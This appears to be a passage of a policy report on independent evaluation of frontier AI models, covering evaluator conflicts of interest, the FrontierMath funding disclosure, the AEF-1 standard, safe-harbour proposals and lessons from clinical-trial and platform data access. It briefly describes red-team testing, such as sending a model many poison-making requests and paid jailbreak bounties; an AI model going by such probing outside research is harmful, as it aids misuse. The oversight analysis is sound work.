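Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic raises the most serious questions about conflicts of interest. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two also have a joint business group, under a partnership that Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* dates to December 2025. NPR says the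 group's purpose is to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in business, and notes that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the same day calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. The joint business group appears to break the second condition. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a damning report on Claude could make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's clients.

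Anthropic told AFP that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The deal is non-exclusive (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*), so Anthropic can compare Accenture's findings with those of others. Readers can make the same comparison only if Accenture publishes enough, and Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it.

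Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still have other ties to them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some links are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

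Charnock and colleagues prefer disclosing and managing conflicts of interest to a blanket ban on people with past connections. They also suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. With rotation, however, each new team must learn the company's systems from the beginning.

#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test may also get to see the questions. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems kept mostly private so that models could not learn the answers. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

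Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate holdout set to check the results.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. A better test is to compare a model's score on the holdout problems with its score on equally hard problems that OpenAI had seen. A model that had learned the answers should do noticeably worse on the holdout. The lack of disclosure was the bigger failure, because in December readers took the result as a score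 on an independent test.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to deal with these problems through a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions. SecureBio helped to write it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. SecureBio groups the main conditions under five headings and explains how it meets each one:

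| Condition | How SecureBio applies it | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for versions close to the final product and versions without safeguards; says publicly if its access was inadequate | Which versions it provides, and for how long |
| Few conflicts of interest | Never accepts funding that depends on results; discloses funding and other conflicts | Whether to invite the evaluator again |
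| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text of its reports | Which subjects it invites the evaluator to study |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports the tests, tools, settings, model versions and time it had | Whether anyone else can test the same version |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous or proprietary material, but not unfavourable results; says whether redactions affect its conclusions | What it claims as confidential, at least initially |

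*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the access that AEF-1 calls for. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they would have access to its internal workings. A fixed list of permitted questions would not meet the minimum, because an evaluator could not follow up a surprising answer. AEF-1 also calls for enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.

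SecureBio's four-day test shows how the standard can help readers judge results. SecureBio could not make OpenAI allow 20 days, but it disclosed the shortfall, so readers know to treat a reassuring result with more caution. However, the standard is voluntary and relies on evaluators to report on themselves. An evaluator that insists on every condition may lose work to one that does not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

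### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies no longer choose their own evaluators. Every company that needs an evaluation would pay a compulsory fee into a fund. An administrator, independent of both the companies and the evaluators, would invite bids, choose an evaluator with the right expertise and pay it at agreed stages. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

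The model comes partly from American accounting. Public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors and can take legal action against companies that don't pay. Kalkar and colleagues contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, so the company cannot simply take that money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the Oversight Board needs further contributions from Meta to keep operating.

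Tech Policy Press published a more modest plan for frontier AI companies to pool money voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. This could begin sooner, and no single company would be paying its own evaluator. But companies that disliked the findings could stop contributing, so a voluntary fund would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators without removing it.

A compulsory fund would need legislation, as would mandatory AI audits, and most of the bodies in the proposal don't exist yet. Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from such a fund. The fund would also have few evaluators to choose from. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, estimates that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

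### Researchers the developer did not choose

Most academics will never receive an invitation from a developer, but several AI companies run researcher access programmes that give successful applicants free credits to use their models. OpenAI's programme, for example, has offered up to $1,000. That would pay for many short questions but, at Anthropic's top price, perhaps only 25 attempts at a task as long as the RNA test. The credits don't include access to the developer's own records.

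These programmes still let the company choose the researchers. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African AI evaluation projects and treated credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access achieved at most partial independence. The sample is small and the study relied on documents, but the problem is not specific to Africa. A university team elsewhere would face it if its credits ran out halfway through a study.

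#### The safe harbour proposal

Researchers with paid accounts also risk suspension, because a test for dangerous behaviour can look like an attempt to misuse the model. In March 2024, researchers published an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, alongside a paper by Longpre and colleagues. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, they complained that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into models' weaknesses, and that companies could enforce these terms by suspending accounts. There was often no formal way to appeal. The risk alone could deter researchers who needed the same accounts for other work.

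Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith research, a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws responsibly. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this work. The company could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet applicants to tell researchers from criminals. It would also give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

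A researcher might send a model 2,000 requests for help with making poisons to see how often it refuses, and an automated system might block her account after the first 50. A technical safe harbour would let her register the study beforehand and finish it. The protection could also attract people who only pretend to do research, so it is important to vet applicants.

OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards, which gives those people permission to try. But OpenAI vetted the participants in its 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so they could not freely tell the public about flaws they found. Stanford's 2025 review found no company with comprehensive protection for outside researchers. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues still recommended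 an explicit safe harbour, even for evaluators whom a company had invited.

A safe harbour would let more people test models without asking permission, but it would not give them access to the developer's evaluation data. Social media research offers a closer comparison, because outsiders in that field have spent years trying to get records from companies.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

For the 2020 American election, Meta (then called Facebook) let academics study how its platforms affected voters. It approached two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chose 15 more. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over their papers' content. They registered their plans in advance, and Meta could object to publication only on privacy or legal grounds. These terms were better than most AI evaluators get today.

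Meta's employees, however, handled the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom the project appointed its independent observer, called the result "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. He judged the research trustworthy but did not recommend it as a model for future work. The academics depended on Meta's staff to learn what they could ask for, because the staff knew what data existed and how Meta's systems worked.

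In one experiment, researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months, and found no significant effect on political polarisation. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so users with the ordinary feed had been seeing an unusual version of it. The finding may be right for those months, but it is weaker evidence about Facebook in normal times, and readers could draw too broad a conclusion from it even if nobody falsified anything.

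### Applying for data under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives a regulator the decision that Meta made in 2020. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it lets approved researchers obtain non-public data to study systemic risks there, such as harm to elections or to children. Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's handles many applications because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. An application goes through these steps:

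1. The researcher looks at the platform's published overview of its data and decides what the study needs.
2. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the coordinator in the platform's home country or to the one in their own, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
3. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. It must also disclose the study's funding, explain why the data are necessary and promise to publish the results free of charge.
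4. The coordinator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request that sets out the data, the deadline and the means of access, which may be a secure computing environment.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
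6. The researcher analyses the data and publishes the results. The coordinator can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

The platform therefore cannot turn down a researcher because of past criticism or an awkward question. Independent panels similarly help decide who gets access to some clinical-trial data. Researchers still have to know what data to request, though the published overview should help.

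The EU adopted the Act in 2022, but the detailed rules for these applications took effect only on 29 October 2025. Given the time limits, a researcher who applied on the first day might have waited until spring 2026 for any data. The same article also gives researchers a simpler right, to collect data already public on a platform, and that right has a longer record.

The record of researchers' access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act is discouraging. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine punished the obstruction, but researchers had already lost time and perhaps the chance to study a particular election.

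Article 40 was not designed for AI developers and does not give researchers a general right to the records of model tests. A similar law for AI could make it much harder for developers to pick sympathetic researchers, but it could not by itself ensure that the data were correct.

Facebook mistakenly gave researchers faulty data through Social Science One, a partnership with academics that began in 2018. The large dataset covered the links Facebook users saw and shared. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had just published. The company admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. Researchers had been working with the data for more than a year, and Giglietto could spot the error only because Facebook had published other figures to compare it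 with.

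## How clinical trials came to disclose their results

Like AI developers, drug companies fund and run tests of their own products, and those tests favour the sponsor's product more often than tests by others do. Until about 2005, a company could largely decide which results anyone outside the regulator saw. Rules in the United States and Europe now require disclosure at up to three points: when a trial begins, after it ends, and after a regulator rules on the drug.

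### Registration, summary results and study reports

A trial's sponsor (the company, university or doctor responsible for it) first enters the trial in a public register, around the time it starts. The largest register is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. The entry names the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked.

Registration makes it hard to hide that a trial took place. It also exposes outcome switching, in which a sponsor measures many things and then presents whichever one improved as the original goal. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat a placebo on any one measure. If the sponsor tries ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 22%.

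The sponsor next posts summary results in the register, usually a year after the trial. These tables show how patients did on each outcome and what side effects they had. Posting them stops a sponsor from hiding a bad result by never writing it up.

The diabetes drug Avandia shows what such tables can reveal. In 2004, its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, settled a lawsuit over another of its drugs, the antidepressant paroxetine. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes it as a $2.5 million case about suppressed evidence that paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. The company also agreed that year to post details of all its trials online. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers who pooled trials of Avandia found growing signs that it harmed the heart. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) calls the release of unpublished results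 critical to that discovery. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) suspended Avandia in 2010.

The third layer is the clinical study report, which companies write for regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and includes the trial's protocol (its detailed plan), the analysis plan and long tables of results. Readers can use it to catch subtler problems, such as a serious side effect that a journal article leaves out or a definition that makes the drug look better.

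### Antidepressant trials that journals left out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a list of trials long before the public did. A company must register with the FDA any trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, and must specify the trial's methods in advance. Researchers could therefore compare the trials the FDA knew about with those doctors could read.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, against the published literature. For the eight older drugs, they got the reviews from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. They searched the journals for each trial and wrote to the companies about any they couldn't find.

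| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite that view | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 apparent successes (94%), but the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). In the 11 trials that journals presented too favourably, the drug had not done clearly better than the placebo on the primary outcome. Two of the articles played down that result, and nine omitted it.

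Doctors who relied on the journals also had reason to think the drugs were more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues found that the average gap between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average.

Missing trials account for only part of the difference. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data give a gap of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 exaggeration came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from how the articles reported the rest. Making companies publish every trial would not have fixed the second problem.

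Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Public summary results help in either case, because a sponsor can post them without a journal's approval.

### The four-year campaign for the Tamiflu reports

Even a complete list of trials and results may leave important questions open, as happened with Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it. Health agencies expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Doshi and colleagues trace most claims of these benefits to one 2003 article, which pooled ten trials Roche had run. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

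Regulators disagreed about what the trials showed. The FDA concluded that Roche had not shown that the drug reduced complications and required the company to say so on the label, but the EMA accepted that the drug did reduce them.

In 2009, a team from Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence, was updating its review of Tamiflu and asked Roche for the data behind the ten trials. Roche first replied that another group was already doing a similar analysis. It then offered a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract's existence confidential. The reviewers refused to sign because the terms would have prevented them from showing readers where their findings came from.

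On 8 December 2009, Roche promised in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to make the full study reports available "within the coming days". It provided about 3,200 pages of extracts instead. The reviewers did not immediately realise that the extracts were incomplete and lacked, for example, the full protocols and the record of changes to them.

Roche later cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property as further reasons for withholding the rest, and questioned whether some of the reviewers were independent. In April 2011, it told the reviewers, "You have all the detail you need to undertake a review". Confidentiality was a legitimate concern, but as Doshi and colleagues point out, it could hardly apply to a trial protocol, and Roche could have removed personal details from the rest.

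The reviewers also obtained tens of thousands of pages from the EMA through a freedom of information request. But the EMA itself lacked the full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

The reviewers received the full reports in late 2013, after what they called a four-year campaign with the *BMJ*, according to MDedge. Cochrane's *Tamiflu and Relenza* states that the team's April 2014 review drew on full reports of 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of Relenza, a similar drug, and that the researchers examined more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents.

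Cochrane's 2006 review reported that Tamiflu reduced lung complications. The 2014 review found that the drug shortened symptoms by about half a day, but found no good evidence that it reduced complications or hospital admissions (summarised in U.S. Pharmacist's *How Effective Are Neuraminidase Inhibitors in Influenza?*, 2014).

The reports contained details that the journal articles had left out, including serious side effects in trials whose articles didn't mention any. They also explained why Roche sometimes classed pneumonia as a complication of flu and sometimes as a side effect. This choice can change the result, because a case classed as a side effect isn't counted as a complication that the drug failed to prevent.

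Roche rejected the review's conclusions and called its methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Some scientists also thought the reviewers had understated the drug's benefits. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites a later analysis, funded by a Roche grant, which found that symptoms were about a day shorter in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. It found no benefit in patients who had similar symptoms but no confirmed flu.

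The two sides were partly answering different questions. A doctor with a test result wants to know how well the drug works in people who have flu, while a government planning to give it to everyone with a fever should care more about the average effect across all of them. All 107 study reports used in the review became public in April 2014, according to CEBM, an Oxford research centre for evidence-based medicine. The reports have not settled every dispute about Tamiflu, but researchers no longer have to rely on Roche's summary of its own trials. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* has since used the Roche reports for a new analysis.

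### The rules now in force

The main rules differ in how much they require and in what happens to a sponsor who ignores them:

| Rule | Who discloses what, and where | Deadline | What they may withhold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' requirement (2005) | Researchers who want to publish in a participating journal enter the trial in a public register | Before the first patient joins | Nothing that the register requires | The journal rejects the article |
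| US law of 2007 and its 2017 rule | Sponsors of most trials of FDA-regulated products after the first phase post registration details, summary results and the protocol on ClinicalTrials.gov | Registration within 21 days of the first patient joining; results a year after the last measurement of the primary outcome | Personal details and trade secrets in the protocol; sponsors can apply to delay results | Up to $15,107 a day; possible loss of government grants |
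| EMA Policy 0070 | The EMA publishes the study reports that companies send it when they apply to sell a drug | Within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion | Personal data and commercially confidential information | No fine, but the EMA already holds the reports |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Sponsors of drug trials in the EU submit registration details, summary results, a plain-language summary and, for trials used in an application to sell a drug, the study report to a public EU portal | Registration before the trial; summaries a year after it ends; study report 30 days after the decision on the drug | Personal data; commercially confidential information, unless the public interest outweighs it | Each country sets its own |

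#### The journals' requirement

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced its trial registration requirement in 2004. The registration rate rose by 73% within five months in 2005, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

The editors could not fine anyone, but they timed their requirement well. A company has to register a trial before it knows the result, when it still hopes to publish a success in a major journal. If the trial then fails, its registry entry is already public. The requirement does little about sponsors who never wanted to publish, and many journals that claim to support it still accept trials that were registered late or not at all.

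#### The US law

The 2007 American law required registration and summary results for many trials, but sponsors and regulators disagreed for years about which ones. The government's detailed rule, which took effect in 2017, defined the covered trials clearly enough for outsiders to identify most of them from the register. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the law also applies to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

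Under the American rule, sponsors can apply to delay reporting a trial's results if regulators have not yet approved the product or the new use being tested. The rule also does not require them to publish the clinical study report.

#### The European rules

Publishing study reports became routine in Europe under Policy 0070, which the EMA adopted in 2014. The agency published the first reports in October 2016 but suspended publication in December 2018 to cope with its Brexit-related move from London. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines from October 2020 and resumed publication in September 2023, starting with drugs that contain new active ingredients.

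A second stage adds further applications, including those to use an existing drug for a new disease. The EMA planned to exclude generics and biosimilars, which are copies or near-copies of existing drugs (Quigley, 2024, *Clinical data publication*). It planned to start this stage in April 2025, but the software company Instem dates the launch to May in *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*.

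The pause left a gap that may be permanent. According to Certara's *Recap of EMA's Policy 0070 Restart Webinar*, the EMA does not plan to ask for the data on drugs it authorised during the pause. Researchers who want the study reports for those drugs will have to request them individually.

Companies propose their own redactions under Policy 0070, and the EMA reviews them. The EMA expects study reports to contain little or no commercially confidential information. This exception is much narrower than the one Roche claimed for Tamiflu, when it held that it could withhold most of the reports.

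The Clinical Trials Regulation began to apply in January 2022 and has covered all new drug trials in the EU since January 2023. At first, sponsors could postpone the publication of some documents for up to seven years after a trial. The EMA abolished these postponements under revised rules that took effect in June 2024. In exchange, it now publishes fewer types of documents, and sponsors can still redact the ones it publishes.

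The two European systems overlap, but each covers trials that the other misses. Policy 0070 applies to trials anywhere in the world if a company uses them to seek approval in the EU. The Regulation applies to trials in the EU, including university trials that no company will submit for approval. If a company abandons a drug without seeking approval, the public should get summary results from any EU trials but will usually not get the study reports.

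### How many sponsors comply

The registers let outsiders count missing results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the American register for *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) and found 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 on time (40.9%) and 964 late, and had reported nothing for the other 1,523. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

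An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the trials whose results were due under the EU rules that applied in 2018. Those rules predate the Clinical Trials Regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of how well sponsors comply now.

The latest US analysis, done internally by the FDA (2026), found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. That is only somewhat lower than the 36.2% in 2019, and the two analyses may not have selected trials in the same way. On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to have missed the reporting requirements for over 3,000 trials.

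DeVito and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences between trials, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. The US government reported only 31.4% of its own trials on time. Sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that many of the missing results belong to people without staff to handle the paperwork. Once a trial was overdue, however, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies too often suppress unfavourable results, and some surely do, but this does not explain most of these findings.

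University trials also show that results missing from the registry are sometimes published in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results for 46% and published journal articles on 69%, though the law did not cover all of these trials. Researchers had registered only 64% of the trials before starting them.

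#### Why nobody has paid a fine

A sponsor that reports trial results a year late could in theory owe about $5.5 million in fines. The FDA had collected no fines by September 2019, though DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected more than $4 billion.

The FDA normally begins enforcement with a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the FDA can send a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem before it can be fined. The FDA has sent 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices since 2013, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices showed no fine in any of the eight cases.

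This is partly deliberate. In 2018, the FDA told DeVito and colleagues that its goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action". It said it focused on repeat offenders and on trials with higher risks or major importance to public health. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, later petitioned it to impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to penalties, citing its discretion.

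The penalty's size may also make it harder to impose. Half of the overdue or reported trials that DeVito and colleagues studied had 57 participants or fewer, and two of the eight formal notices went to individual doctors. A fine of $15,000 a day would be too large for many such trials, and fining government sponsors would be awkward. Smaller fines that the FDA imposed routinely would probably work better than large ones that sponsors never expect to pay.

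DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. Being listed can embarrass a university or company but does not force it to report.

#### Whether disclosure improved

There is some evidence that the rules helped despite weak enforcement. In a 2022 study, Turner and his co-authors repeated the antidepressant comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). By the same study's count, they had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs. Journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much, by 0.05 standard deviations rather than 0.10.

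All 22 trials in that study with a registry number were published in a journal, although two appeared only in a joint article that made their negative results look positive. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published. This suggests that registration may make a trial harder to leave unpublished. But the unregistered trials were probably older, and companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity in the meantime. With only four drugs, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the rules.

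### What regulators still keep to themselves

Regulators receive far more than they publish. The FDA gets the data on each patient, and its statisticians use them to check the company's analysis. The public normally gets the FDA's written review of the drug. Researchers can request other documents, but Doshi and colleagues found that this could take months or years. They also found that regulators had no public inventory of their files, so researchers had to guess what to ask for, as with Meta's election studies.

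The published reviews can have gaps too. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release on the trials of six antidepressants. The files left out the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo. The researchers found data for four of the nine on GlaxoSmithKline's trial website.

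The FDA also keeps secret whether a given trial is linked to an application for a new drug, because it considers this commercially confidential. In some cases, that link determines whether the sponsor has to report results. DeVito and colleagues left those trials out of their count, and some of the sponsors may have broken the law without anyone outside the FDA being able to tell.

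## How researchers obtain patient-level trial data

Registers and study reports mostly give results for groups of patients. To reanalyse a trial, a researcher usually needs patient-level data, which is the de-identified record of each participant. These records are roughly the medical equivalent of item-level results and transcripts in AI. The FDA does not routinely release them, so researchers apply to the company that ran the trial, often through an intermediary.

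Three intermediaries have handled many of these requests: the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, the nonprofit Vivli, and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), a website that a group of drug companies set up.

### One request through YODA

Suppose a psychiatrist wants to know whether the antipsychotic risperidone works as well in patients over 60 as in younger ones. She can't learn this from an average across all patients. Johnson & Johnson, which developed the drug, has shared trial data through YODA since 2014.

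A researcher first looks for suitable trials among the more than 500 that the YODA Project lists. If the one she wants isn't there, she can ask for it. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers had asked about 207 unlisted trials by August 2018, and that Johnson & Johnson could make 124 of them available. The company most often said no because a trial was still running or had only recently finished, or because it was outside the programme's scope, as early trials in healthy volunteers are. It did not turn down any for being impossible to de-identify.

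The psychiatrist then takes a short course on the contract, declares her conflicts of interest and submits a proposal stating her question, the trials she needs and her methods. YODA publishes the proposal once she has access, so readers can check whether her paper follows it. This works much like trial registration but is a little weaker, because she may already know the trials' published results when she writes the proposal.

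Clinical researchers at YODA review each proposal without knowing who the applicant is or who funds them. They check that it has a clear scientific purpose, that it could add to general medical knowledge, and that the data can answer the question. They also consider whether summary data would be enough. Johnson & Johnson does its own blinded check of whether it can prepare the data and whether anyone is already doing similar work, though overlap is not a reason to refuse. In one case, a researcher wanted to study why patients failed screening for the company's cancer trials, and went ahead even after the company warned that the trials had not always recorded the reasons.

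YODA makes the final decision. If its reviewers can't judge a proposal's merit, they consult outside experts and an independent steering committee. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026), YODA aims to decide within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed contract. The contract is between Yale and the psychiatrist's university, lasts a year and can be renewed.

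A researcher normally does the analysis on a secure online platform, which has statistical software such as R and Stata but does not let her download the patient data. Users of the early platform told YODA that it was hard to learn and sometimes closed without warning, losing their work. They also had trouble uploading data from other companies' trials, so some had to combine patient-level data from one company with published averages from another. YODA later changed the platform, which also ended a shortage of places on it.

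When a researcher finishes her analysis, she must report the results even if no journal publishes them, and destroy any local copies of the data. She can still look at the data for five years to answer questions about her paper, but she needs new approval for any new analysis.

### Who decides and who pays

| | YODA | Vivli | CSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews requests | YODA, with outside experts in difficult cases | Vivli's independent committee, or another reviewer that the data's contributor has approved | An independent panel managed by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity |
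| Grounds for refusal | Weak scientific purpose; unsuitable data; use in litigation or business | The contributor's own requirements; US sanctions and data-security rules | Failure to meet basic requirements; conflict of interest or competitive risk; the panel's scientific objections |
| Who signs the contract with the researcher's institution | Yale | Vivli | The company that owns the data |
| Who pays for the service | Companies, through grants; researchers pay nothing | Mainly member organisations and charitable funders | The participating companies |

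The influential American report *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (Institute of Medicine, 2015) recommended that an independent panel, rather than the trial's sponsor, review requests for data, because a sponsor's conflict of interest could cause mistrust. YODA follows this advice most fully, while Vivli lets contributors choose another arrangement.

Companies decide which trials a researcher can apply for, even when an independent panel reviews the proposals. CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) shows that researchers had asked 12 companies about 1,791 unlisted trials by September 2022, and that the companies had refused 1,034 of them (58%). GlaxoSmithKline agreed to 71% of the trials it was asked about, and Astellas to 10%. The review panel approved 484 proposals and rejected 91 or sent them back for resubmission. Companies clearly refused more often than the panel did, although the company figures count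 trials and the panel figures count proposals.

All three services also depend on money from companies whose data they share. YODA tries to reassure outsiders by publishing every review and decision, including the company's blinded check. Critics can therefore look for signs of favouritism, which they can't do when an AI developer chooses its evaluators in private.

### The clauses of a data use agreement

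If the psychiatrist also wants to study a rival company's drug, she may need data from Vivli. Her university would then sign the standard agreement that Vivli (2025) publishes.

The agreement limits the researcher to the analysis in her approved plan. If she wondered halfway through whether the drug also affected patients' sleep, she would need approval for another plan. This makes it harder to search the data until something interesting turns up, but it also delays good-faith follow-up questions.

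The researcher must not intentionally try to identify a patient, a patient's relative or a member of the trial's staff. She also must not combine the data with other sources in a way that could identify someone. She must take reasonable security measures, and must not share her password or tamper with Vivli's technical protections.

She can share the data only with outside helpers named in her plan who have signed equally strict terms. A section added to comply with a US Justice Department rule bars her university from selling or giving access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans to China, Russia, Iran or three other countries, or to people and companies closely linked to them. The ban also covers de-identified data.

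If a researcher finds anything that might change the assessment of the drug's risks, she must tell Vivli within 24 hours, and Vivli can inform the company. The company may then alert regulators, doctors or the public before she publishes. She might lose credit for the discovery, but patients shouldn't have to wait for a journal. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* (2015) also states that researchers may tell regulators themselves, which is useful if a company is slow to act. Vivli's agreement doesn't mention this option.

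A researcher who gets trial data through Vivli must make reasonable efforts to publish in a peer-reviewed journal, and must send Vivli the paper at least 30 days before submitting it. The company that supplied the data can comment on the paper's accuracy and check it for patentable inventions. The researcher can ignore the comments, so the company can't block a conclusion it dislikes. By contrast, OpenAI's sample contract requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing.

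The company can, however, make the researcher delete its confidential information. Vivli's definition of confidential information is broad and includes trial protocols and reports. She might need to quote the protocol to show that the company had switched the trial's main outcome. CSDR's template exempts information that is already public, but Vivli's does not.

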